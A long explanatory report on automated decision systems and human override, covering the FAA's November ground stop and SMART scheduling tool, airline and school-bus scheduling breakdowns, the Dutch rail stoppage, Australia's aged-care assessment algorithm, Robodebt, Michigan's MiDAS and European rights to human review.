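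The FAA could stop departures without knowing what was wrong, and officials were still giving different explanations nearly three weeks later. On 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that a technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November and had trouble again, not realising that the main fibre line was faulty. He forced the change through, which flooded a backup copper line with signals, according to WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

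L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the company said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. On 2 December, Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that the router's configuration was "our vendor's error". According to Head Topics' *Duffy seeks stricter FAA contractor oversight*, a digest of other outlets' reports, he also said that the contractor's technicians lacked adequate means to monitor for problems.

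These accounts could all be true. A faulty line may have kept the router from configuring itself, and the forced installation may then have exposed the incompatibility. But the fix depends on the main cause. If it was the technician's decision, the FAA needs to supervise its contractor more closely. If the routers can't work together, a careful technician could cause the same flood, and the manufacturer has to change the software, as L3Harris has asked it to do. The cause matters because the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

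Both sides also have money at stake. L3Harris receives about $1 billion a year to maintain the network, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The FAA's finding was preliminary, so it is too early to accept either side's version in full.

This was a network failure, so controllers had no algorithmic decision about flights to overrule. They still had the skill and authority to direct planes, but the radar and radio they needed relied on a shared network. The flood disrupted the backup lines as well.

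A separate backup line can also fail before anyone needs it. On 21 September 2026, a circuit failed at the FAA's Philadelphia facility. When officials tried to switch to the backup line, they found that a railway construction crew had accidentally cut it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast. If someone cuts a backup line once a year on average and technicians check it monthly, it will be down without their knowing about 4 percent of the time. Daily checks reduce this to about 0.1 percent.

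### SMART and the right to reject a suggestion

The FAA launched a new scheduling tool on the day of the Philadelphia failure. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) looks for congestion before it develops. It began with the three main airports around Washington, and on 10 November the FAA announced its extension to all 22 regional centres. Air Space Intelligence, a company that had made similar software for airlines, built SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

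SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather forecasts, airline schedules, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. From these it recommends routes and departure times. According to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, it uses machine learning to make predictions and isn't a generative model. FAA specialists in Washington review its output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities. Local managers can accept or reject the recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for keeping planes apart. On the day of the ground stop, officials said they were checking for a link with SMART, but Duffy denied that SMART was the cause.

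The FAA claims that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first weeks, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. That is fewer than four flights a day over about seven weeks, and a total saving of 30 hours of flying time. The result is modest for a trial in one region, and it was reported by the agency that bought the tool. A better test would compare similar days with and without SMART, and count the delays that rerouted planes cause for others.

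On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it had answered their questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period and the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch. Officials say phased testing and staff training came first.

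WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said in September it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART". It therefore couldn't judge the tool's effect on its members. Others may have tested SMART, but controllers could probably have pointed out which suggestions are hard to carry out in a busy hour. Dave Riley, a retired controller, isn't worried about safety, since people still separate the planes. He called SMART "another tool in the toolbox" and doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

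For now, a manager who rejects a suggestion can usually fall back on the route or departure time the airline had planned. By the FAA's figures, a flight loses about ten minutes on average when this happens. This could change if airlines start building their schedules around the tool. Bedford has said the FAA should manage traffic itself and not let airlines schedule flights however they want.

Suppose an airport can land 60 planes an hour with ordinary methods and 66 with SMART's help. Airlines notice and schedule 66. If managers then switch SMART off, the backlog rule applies:

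66 − 60 = 6 more waiting planes every hour

After ten busy hours, 60 planes are waiting, and the last of them is an hour late. Before SMART, the same airport with the same staff would have had no queue.

Rejecting a single suggestion would also become harder. Suppose SMART recommends sending 20 flights around a storm through a neighbouring centre, and that centre's manager thinks her controllers are already too busy. She can say no, but the flights still need a route. Their original route leads into the storm, and another centre may have given its spare capacity to other flights on the assumption that she would accept. To reject the plan safely, she needs to know why SMART proposed it, have a workable alternative and reach the other centres before the planes take off. If she has only ten minutes for this, she will probably accept the suggestion even when she has good reason to doubt it.

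The FAA could preserve her choice by limiting schedules to what each airport can handle without SMART. In the example, the airport would give up six landings an hour and use the tool only to reduce delays. Airlines would have reason to object, because those landings are worth money every day, while the spare capacity helps only on days when someone needs to reject a plan or switch the tool off.

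## Crew rosters, timetables and bus routes: when people cannot rebuild the plan

An airline with enough planes and pilots can still be unable to fly because the pilots are in the wrong cities or nobody knows which of them may legally work. Railways and school bus services can fail in the same way. All three run on plans that a computer works out in advance. When enough of the plan breaks, staff can ignore the computer, but they can't produce another plan themselves.

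### Covering every flight once

A duty is a series of flights, trains or bus trips that one crew can legally work. Scheduling means choosing a set of duties that covers every flight exactly once at the lowest total cost:

minimise the sum of c(j) · x(j), where for every flight i: the sum of a(i,j) · x(j) = 1

Here c(j) is the cost of duty j, and x(j) is 1 if the airline uses duty j and 0 otherwise. The term a(i,j) is 1 if duty j includes flight i and 0 otherwise.

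Suppose a small airline has five return flights tomorrow, all from the same airport. Flights 1, 3 and 5 take three hours each, and flights 2 and 4 take four. A crew may fly at most nine hours a day. The planner is considering six legal duties:

| Duty | Flights | Flying hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 7 | $4,000 |
| B | 3, 4 | 7 | $4,000 |
| C | 5 | 3 | $2,000 |
| D | 1, 3, 5 | 9 | $7,000 |
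| E | 2, 4 | 8 | $5,000 |
| F | 3, 5 | 6 | $4,500 |

Flight 3 appears in duties B, D and F, so the airline must use exactly one of them. Only two combinations cover each of the five flights exactly once. Duties A, B and C cost $10,000 together, and D and E cost $12,000. The airline chooses the cheaper combination and assigns three crews.

Then the crew for duty A falls ill. The other two crews may fly 18 hours between them and the five flights need only 17, but the missing flights can't simply be added to their duties. The crew on duty B has two hours left, which is too little for either flight. The crew on duty C has six hours left, which is enough for flight 1 or flight 2 but not both. The only way to run all five flights is to switch to duties D and E. The crew on duty C, which expected a single afternoon flight, must come in at dawn for flight 1 and also take over flight 3, even though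 the crew on duty B was ready to fly it. This gives the crew on duty B enough time for flight 2.

A planner can check five flights by eye, but the number of possible duties grows exponentially with their length. If a crew can continue with any of ten flights after each landing, one first flight leads to 1,000 possible duties of four flights and 100 billion of twelve flights, which a crew might fly over three days. Rest rules exclude most of these but still leave too many to list. Scheduling programs therefore start with a short list of duties and give each flight a price based on how expensive it is to cover. They then search for new duties that cost less than the combined price of their flights.

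Planners can mend a few breaks by calling in a reserve crew or swapping two duties. However, a repair can break other duties, as in the example. If each repair forces r further repairs on average, then:

total repairs = first breaks ÷ (1 − r)

If each repair breaks an average of 0.5 other duties, fixing 100 broken duties takes 200 repairs. At an average of 0.9 it takes 1,000, and at 1 or more the repairs never end. The average rises as reserve crews run out, so a control room that copes well with 50 broken duties may fail completely at 500.

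### A record that goes out of date

Recovery software, which repairs a plan during the day, needs the location of every crew and vehicle. On a normal day this is easy, because crews are usually where the plan put them. During a disruption, crews get stranded, change flights or run out of legal working hours, and many can report this only by telephone.

Suppose 5 percent of the correct records become wrong each hour and nobody corrects them. After 12 hours, 0.95^12, or 54 percent, are still right. A flight also needs several people at once. If it needs two pilots and three flight attendants, and each person's record is 90 percent reliable, all five records are right only 59 percent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because when one person's record is wrong, the records of people traveling with them are often wrong too.

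Telephoning everyone takes too long. If 2,000 crew members each need a six-minute call, 50 schedulers will be busy for four hours, and the first answers will be four hours old when they finish. A program that works from these outdated answers may assign a pilot in Denver to a plane in Baltimore. The airline discovers the mistake shortly before departure and has to repair the plan again.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

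On 21 December 2022 a winter storm reached Denver, Southwest's largest station, and soon afterwards Chicago Midway, its second largest. A quarter of the airline's flight crews start and end their work at those two airports, according to chief operating officer Andrew Watterson's testimony to the US Senate, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). Southwest cancelled almost all flights at both airports for about a day and a half. Its crews generally work three days at a time, so a crew that couldn't leave Denver on Thursday also left flights in other cities unstaffed on Friday and Saturday.

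Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure. This time it was cancelling them repeatedly and at short notice, and the schedulers couldn't enter the changes fast enough. Watterson stresses that the crew software never stopped working, but it couldn't reassign crews because their recorded schedules were out of date. Chief executive Bob Jordan later said the software was "having to solve problems that were already in the past".

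Casey Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that one program rearranged planes and passengers with little regard for crews while another rearranged crews, so their plans could contradict each other. Crews waited on hold for hours, and schedulers had to track people by hand. The airline had pilots but couldn't match them to planes. By the union's count, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and Southwest flew 517 planes empty to get aircraft and crews back into position.

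Other airlines used the same crew program in the same storm without trouble, so Murray blames Southwest's outdated practices. This fits Watterson's account, since a program can work well until its records go out of date. But other airlines may have had fewer cancellations to process, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out a software problem. Watterson told senators that the root cause was poor preparation for winter, such as too little de-icing equipment, according to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). The weather probably started the disruption, which then lasted largely because the crew records were out of date.

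On 26 December Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. It used that time to move crews and planes into position and returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) counts more than 16,900 flights that Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed, affecting over two million passengers. The department imposed a $140 million penalty for late refunds, late flight notices and an overloaded call centre, and allowed Southwest to meet most of it by compensating passengers. It closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding, so the order doesn't settle whether the schedule was at fault.

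The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million cash payment Southwest owed, giving the airline credit for spending $112.4 million on its control centre, including software that helps planes and crews recover from disruption. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest had risen from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing its flights. These rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they don't show how the new software would handle another storm of that size.

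Southwest flies many routes directly between cities, and some critics blamed this for its slow recovery. Delta's experience in July 2024 suggests that routing flights through hubs offers little protection. After the faulty CrowdStrike update crashed its computers, Delta kept cancelling flights for days after other large US airlines had largely recovered. Technicians had restarted many of the computers, but the crew-tracking software couldn't process the backlog of changes.

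### Jefferson County's school buses, August 2023

School bus planners usually have weeks to check a plan before anyone depends on it. Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, had about three weeks but couldn't replace a bad plan.

The district was short of drivers, so in 2021 it hired a software company, AlphaRoute, to find start times and routes that needed fewer buses. It later commissioned an audit from Prismatic Services, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*. The auditors found that the district had also asked for less crowded buses and shorter rides, but that AlphaRoute's note of the objectives began with "reduce bus count" and left out both requests.

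Some of the assumptions were also doubtful. The district guessed that a bus needs 60 seconds at each stop and another 10 for each student, and put question marks after both figures. AlphaRoute used 30 and 5. For a run with 12 stops and 50 students, this makes a large difference:

12 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,220 seconds, or about 20 minutes

12 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 610 seconds, or about 10 minutes

If the district's guesses were right, a bus lost 10 minutes on each such run and was half an hour late after three. AlphaRoute had also cut the buffer before the morning bell from 15 or 20 minutes to 5.

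Drivers had mostly been doing two runs each morning and two each afternoon. By January 2024, most buses did three in the morning and more than half did at least four in the afternoon, so one delay could affect several schools. The planners also did not know how many students would ride. The district gave AlphaRoute a list of every student entitled to a seat, but many of them never take the bus. One district leader told the auditors that the district relied on "gut feeling" about how many actually ride.

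According to Prismatic Services, AlphaRoute delivered the final routes around 17 July, 23 days before school began. Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that AlphaRoute disputes this timeline and blames late student data. Principals soon noticed that the runs were too long. Several days before school began, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

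They detected the fault in time but had no other plan to use. The transport department had not helped plan the new start times and routes, and the auditors found that it lacked routing expertise and specialist software. The old routes could not be reused because the district was introducing new start times and new school choice rules on the same day. The district could have postponed the first day of school, but it opened schools on 9 August as planned.

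Some children got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to the Louisville television station WDRB. The district cancelled school for about a week while AlphaRoute sent staff to help. Once all the schools reopened, the last student was getting home around 7 p.m., Government Technology reports. The plan remained poor for months. In January 2024, Prismatic Services observed 12 schools in the morning and saw at least one late bus at 10 of them. The district later bought different software and created a central routing team to run it, according to WDRB.

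AlphaRoute's program may well have correctly solved the problem it was given, but that would have helped little. The people who could have spotted the unrealistic inputs saw the result only when it was nearly too late to change those inputs.

### The Dutch railway stoppage of April 2022

On Sunday 3 April 2022, the main Dutch passenger railway, NS, ran no trains from about noon until the end of the day, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2022). The trouble began with the software NS uses to reassign trains and staff during the day, though the consultancy Railistics notes that an overhead wire also broke at Hoofddorp.

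Bell Labs Consulting, which investigated for NS, found that the railway could no longer see where its trains and staff were. The computers didn't detect the fault, so the automatic backup never started. The outside firms that maintained the systems took a long time to find the cause, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

The software was working again that evening, but its information was out of date, and trains and crews were in the wrong places. NS first hoped to resume service at about 5 p.m., then at 8 p.m., and finally told Computable that it would wait until Monday morning. Staff spent the night moving trains back into position, and Computable (2022) reports that the Monday timetable started well.

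The rail workers' union, FNV Spoor, objected to the complete stop. Its *Open brief naar aanleiding van blamage treinstoring zondag 3 april 2022* (2022) accuses NS of having no plan B and says that NS could have run a reduced service. The claim is based on the judgement of the union's members, but it is plausible. A crew that shuttles one train between two cities all day doesn't need a national plan, as long as the signals work and somebody keeps track of its hours. A paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, lists a recommendation that decision-makers in a crisis give priority to getting travellers home the same day, which fits this view. But NS would have needed to prepare the shuttles beforehand, because arranging them that afternoon required the information it had just lost.

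### Cancelling on purpose

NS and Southwest both recovered by running far fewer trains and flights than they could have. A smaller schedule gives staff fewer duties to assign, and crews that stay where they are don't make the record of crew locations less accurate. Staff can then work out where everyone is and restart from known positions.

Murray criticises Southwest's reset as cutting "with an axe". He says that very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and first officer, and that cancelling them left more crews separated from their planes. Some of those flights probably could have flown, but the schedulers needed a reliable record to know which. Southwest's delay seems harder to defend because, by the airline's own account, crew scheduling had become the main problem by 24 December, two days before it decided on the reset.

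Cutting two-thirds of flights for three days cancels as many flights as closing for two days. If an airline is losing half its flights each day, a reset saves flights when the disorder would otherwise last more than four days. Managers can set the trigger for a reset beforehand, such as a certain number of unassigned crews, as they can for a move to a backup site.

### Simpler patterns and spare crews

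Under a simple plan in which crews fly out and back and sleep at home, most of them start each day in the right place, whatever happened the day before.

Simpler bus plans may cost more. AlphaRoute told the auditors that using the same routes in the morning and afternoon adds 10 percent to the number of buses, though it gave no evidence. In Jefferson County that would mean about 55 more buses, and the district was already short of drivers. But some of the complexity there saved very little. The plan had three main start times and six extra ones, which could in principle let a bus fit in another run, but according to Prismatic Services only 17 buses did so in the morning. Anne Arundel County in Maryland has slightly more students entitled to a seat but uses three start times and 519 buses, compared with Jefferson County's 554 in the morning. Anne Arundel's planners counted how many students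 actually ride. The auditors caution that the two districts aren't fully comparable.

Spare crews help most with ordinary absences. If an airline needs 100 crews and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being unavailable, five reserve crews are enough on about 62 percent of days, and ten are enough on about 99 percent. A storm that closes two large bases makes many crews unavailable at once, and ten reserves can replace only a small share of them.

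Sometimes there are also too few staff for any software to produce a workable roster. IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled thousands of flights in December 2025, mainly because of staffing and planning problems. India had tightened its rules on pilots' night work and weekly rest, and the airline hadn't arranged enough pilots to comply. India's aviation regulator blamed over-optimised operations and poor preparation, though it also found weaknesses in the software. Better software could have given an earlier warning, but no program can build a legal roster when there are too few pilots to cover all the flights. The regulator temporarily relaxed some of the rules, which let the airline assign duties that would otherwise have been illegal.

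Tight schedules save airlines money every day, while disasters are rare. The union put Southwest's loss at about $820 million. If such a failure happens once in ten years and extra slack would halve the loss, it would be worth spending up to $41 million a year on slack. At $250,000 per pilot, that would pay for 164 more pilots, less than 2 percent of the roughly 10,200 the union represents. But Southwest already had pilots it couldn't use, so the money would do more good spent on letting crews report their positions electronically, or on shorter duties at airports where storms are common.

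This calculation also leaves out most of what passengers lose, so an airline that counts only its own costs will buy too little slack. At the Senate hearing, Paul Hudson of the passenger group Flyers' Rights pointed out that airlines set their own reserves, and he asked for a government minimum covering staff and equipment. Such a rule would also have to cover the capacity to reassign crews, since requiring a minimum number of pilots would have helped Southwest little.

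## Benefits and care: when officials are not allowed to override

Southwest's schedulers were free to change the crew rosters but couldn't work out better ones. The officials who assess older Australians for home care often have the opposite problem. An assessor may spend hours with someone, see that the computer's result provides too little help, and know what would be enough, but the law doesn't let her change the result.

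Assessors rarely lack time to intervene, because harm from too little care usually builds over weeks or months, and an assessor can detect and diagnose a mistake soon after she sees the result.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool works

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme of subsidised help for older people who live in their own homes. Applicants need an assessment with the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire linked to two algorithms. The assessors work for outside organisations with five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a web page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

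The assessor visits the person or, in about 24 percent of assessments, telephones. She records his health conditions, what he can do without help and who already helps him. Some answers lead to further questions, and she may use one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, for example of memory or mobility. She can also describe his circumstances in free text. An assessment of someone with complex needs can take up to three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on a Senate hearing.

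She then finalises the questionnaire, which locks her answers, and the result appears on her screen. The classification algorithm takes account of what the person can do, how well existing help meets his needs, and "compounding factors" that make his care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities. It assigns him to one of eight funding levels, to a separate programme of basic support, or to no ongoing help at all. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

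The other algorithm sets his priority, which affects how long he waits. At the end of June 2026, over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The algorithm doesn't use the assessor's free-text notes. Suppose a man can't shower alone, but his daughter helps him every morning. The assessor records this help and notes in the free text that the daughter is moving to another city next month. If the algorithm treats the need as met, it may assign him to level 3 when he will soon need level 5. The assessor can use her note when she writes his support plan, but the plan has to fit the level 3 budget.

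Her screen has two buttons, Accept and Override. She may override the result to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home, but not to move the man from level 3 to level 5. The software would let her make that change, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* bars assessors from making it and bars delegates, the officials who formally make the decision, from approving it.

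A delegate can send an assessment back for the assessor to correct a wrong answer. This doesn't help the man in the example, because every answer in his record is correct. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for, an official replied that they check whether assessors have filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision consists of running the algorithm and confirming that the answers represent the person accurately.

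Software can also prevent officials from using a power the law gives them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) concerns a system that automatically cancelled jobseekers' income support. Parliament had changed the law so that officials could consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but nobody had changed the software to match, so officials had no chance to do so.

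### How the power to override disappeared

Work on the IAT began in 2020. In 2022, assessors tested it on actors, with an override function available, in a trial that Flinders University oversaw. In 2023, they used it for 22,002 real assessments.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the 2023 trial in a report that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The consultants mainly considered whether the data could support a system that worked alongside human funding decisions. Their remit did not include whether it could replace the human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding.

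The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that official guidance in May 2025 allowed assessors to override the result, but the manual for November forbade it. Officials later told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the power before the 2024–25 budget. If so, the government made that decision about a year before it issued the May 2025 guidance. Providers and assessors said they heard of the change only a few days before the new system began on 1 November 2025.

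The released papers include talking points for officials to use when phoning the assessment organisations on the eve of the launch. One expected question was how anyone would know that the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on over 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgement to fill in the questionnaire. This doesn't really answer the question, because those assessments came from the trial, and Taylor Fry's review of the trial had not examined whether the human decision-maker could be removed.

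The department says that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each funding level and does not allow a different one. That explains why assessors must comply, but not why the government wanted such a rule, since it could have written one with an exception.

### The argument from consistency

The government's main reason is that assessors with more freedom treated similar people differently. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate inquiry that under the old programme the result depended partly on where people lived and who assessed them. About 20 to 25 percent of approved packages were at level four, then the highest, but the share reached 60 percent in some jurisdictions. He also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

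A gap that wide suggests inconsistency, although some places may have sicker people. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people also leave money unspent when they can't find a carer. When an MP complained that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed care providers' limited capacity, according to Head Topics.

A consistent system can still be wrong. Suppose ten people all need level 5. Human assessors put four of them at level 5, three at level 4 and three at level 6. An algorithm puts all ten at level 4. The algorithm is more consistent, but it gives everyone too little, while the assessors get four cases right and the correct level on average.

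It isn't clear how far the IAT resembles this example. A Hindustan Times article argues that the IAT's developers relied on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, and that nobody has published evidence comparing the results with the care people actually needed. The article also points out that errors compound across the 11 tests. If an assessor uses four tests and each is right 95 percent of the time, all four are right only 81 percent of the time (0.95^4), although one wrong test may not change the funding level.

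Consistency also applies only to what the tool records. The man whose daughter is leaving gets the same funding as a man with identical answers whose daughter is staying. The department calls this equal treatment, but an assessor who has met both men may reasonably disagree.

A ban on overrides may not remove the assessors' discretion. An assessor who can't change the level can still record that someone is "completely unable" to do something the person can do with some help. The department monitors use of the override button but would find slanted answers much harder to detect. If many assessors did this, funding would again depend on who did the assessment, and the data for improving the algorithm would get worse.

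The concern about cost is more convincing. Moving up one funding level adds between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. More than 390,000 people were receiving ongoing packages in June 2026. If assessors raised a tenth of them by one level, at an average of A$10,000 each, it would cost A$390 million a year. That is under 1 percent of the A$44 billion aged care budget, but the government would still have to find the money, perhaps from funding for people in the queue. Fewer hospital stays might offset some of the cost. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee blamed the automated scoring for delays that raise costs and put people in hospital.

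The government could limit the cost without banning overrides, for example by requiring a written reason and a second clinician's agreement. Australia's disability insurance scheme had a looser arrangement in 2023. A program generated a typical package of support, officials could modify it, and a delegate had to approve it, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*.

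### Where the dispute stands

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry in April 2026. At first he examined the complaints but not the algorithm, which some critics found absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026).

By mid-2026 the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, had introduced a bill to restore the override. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the bill would let qualified assessors change a result that was wrong in their clinical judgement. Decision notices would have to explain how officials had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the result was wrong could be reassessed.

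The government made narrower changes. In June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. In July it announced an escalation route through which assessors can refer complex cases to the department. Assessors can change the information entered into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding.

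The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. It recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department only "noted" this recommendation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate. But his office didn't test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or count its mistakes, so the report makes a stronger case against the legal arrangement than against the algorithm.

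In late November a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law, so assessors evidently still lacked the power to override a year after the launch. Ruston's bill had not given it to them. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

The Ombudsman doubts that referral to the department is enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. Referral does have one advantage over an appeal, which is that the assessor starts it, so the older person doesn't have to. But a central office can become a bottleneck. If assessors do 200,000 assessments a year and refer one in 50, the department will receive 4,000 cases, or about 16 each working day.

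### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the IAT to Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's welfare authorities ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover benefits they believed they had overpaid. A Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023.

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office could supply a figure for income over the whole year, so the scheme divided it by 26 and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

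Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefit:

13 × 2,000 = 26,000 for the year

26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 in every fortnight, on average

Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight for someone without income, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The woman rightly received A$600 each time. With an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to much less:

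600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 200

The scheme therefore calculates that she received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200, but she owes nothing. Someone who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and hid it while on benefit really would owe A$5,200. Both people have the same income for the year, so the tax figure can justify further questions but can't prove a debt.

Officials used to ask those questions, often by getting payslips from employers. Under Robodebt the authorities instead wrote to the person and asked her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or could no longer find payslips from years earlier, they could use the average. This reversed the burden of proof, since the government should have had to show that she owed money.

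Averaging also shifted work from officials to individuals. If an official needs two hours to get one person's payslips, 10,000 cases take 20,000 hours. Averaging saves the government nearly all of that time, but leaves 10,000 people to look for records that an official could have demanded from their employers.

The comparison with the IAT is only partly fair. Robodebt used a false figure to claim money the government had no legal right to. The IAT applies rules the government wrote for it, and an assessor checks the facts first. But both systems removed the step where an official could see that the result made no sense and stop it.

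The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions should get plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and that the government should publish its business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation and called the IAT a "technological black box". In an internal email in October 2025, one official had written that the IAT wasn't a black box because independent experts could examine it, but acknowledged that the Aged Care Rules didn't give the equations for the compounding factors. The department published information about the classification algorithm in October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was unclear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

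### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan went further than Robodebt by automatically accusing people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared what people on unemployment benefit had declared with what employers had reported. Between 2013 and 2015, it could detect a mismatch, find the person guilty of fraud and start collecting the money without staff involvement.

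MiDAS also spread income evenly over the weeks of a quarter, so it could make the same mistake as in the Robodebt example. It sent people a questionnaire with a short deadline, often through an online account they had stopped using when they found work. The system could treat a failure to answer as evidence of fraud. People then owed the benefit plus a penalty several times as large, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

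When Michigan's unemployment agency later re-examined the fully automated findings, it reversed the great majority. It also reversed many findings that had involved staff. So adding a person is not enough if that person mostly confirms the system's output. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, years after some of them had lost the money.

### The right to a human decision in Europe

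The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people some protection against such systems. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

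The word "solely" leaves a gap. A bank can buy a credit score from another company and have a clerk refuse every applicant whose score is low. The bank can then say that a person made the decision, and the company can say that it only supplied a number.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly presumes that a recommendation counts as a decision when staff rely on it heavily. How much reliance counts as "strong" is still open to argument.

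The UK, which had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions in many more situations, as long as they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement. The role of an Australian delegate who must accept the algorithm's funding level probably wouldn't meet that test.

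None of this guarantees that an official can correct a result before it takes effect. (Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight.) The right to human intervention usually helps only someone who has already received a decision and asks for a person to intervene. The reviewer also needs the power to reach a different result, because applying the same formula again will give the same answer.

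### Overriding before and appealing after

An assessor's override would change the funding level before the older person received a decision, while an appeal comes afterwards. In Australia, the person or a registered supporter has 28 days to ask in writing for a review.

| | Override by the assessor | Appeal by the older person |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to notice the mistake | Someone who sees many cases | Someone who usually sees one |
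| Who does the work | The assessor, who already knows the facts | The person or family, then a reviewer who starts afresh |
| When the correction comes | Before the first decision | Weeks or months after it |
| Who is likely to miss out | People whose assessor sees no problem | People who are too ill, confused or tired to complain |

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls for human oversight and accessible review. Appeals are necessary because assessors make mistakes too, but judging by the figures, appeals seem to be a poor substitute for an override.

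According to Liao, people asked for 989 reviews in roughly the first seven months of the new system, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. That is about ten times as many per month. Publicity and the move to a new programme probably account for some of the increase.

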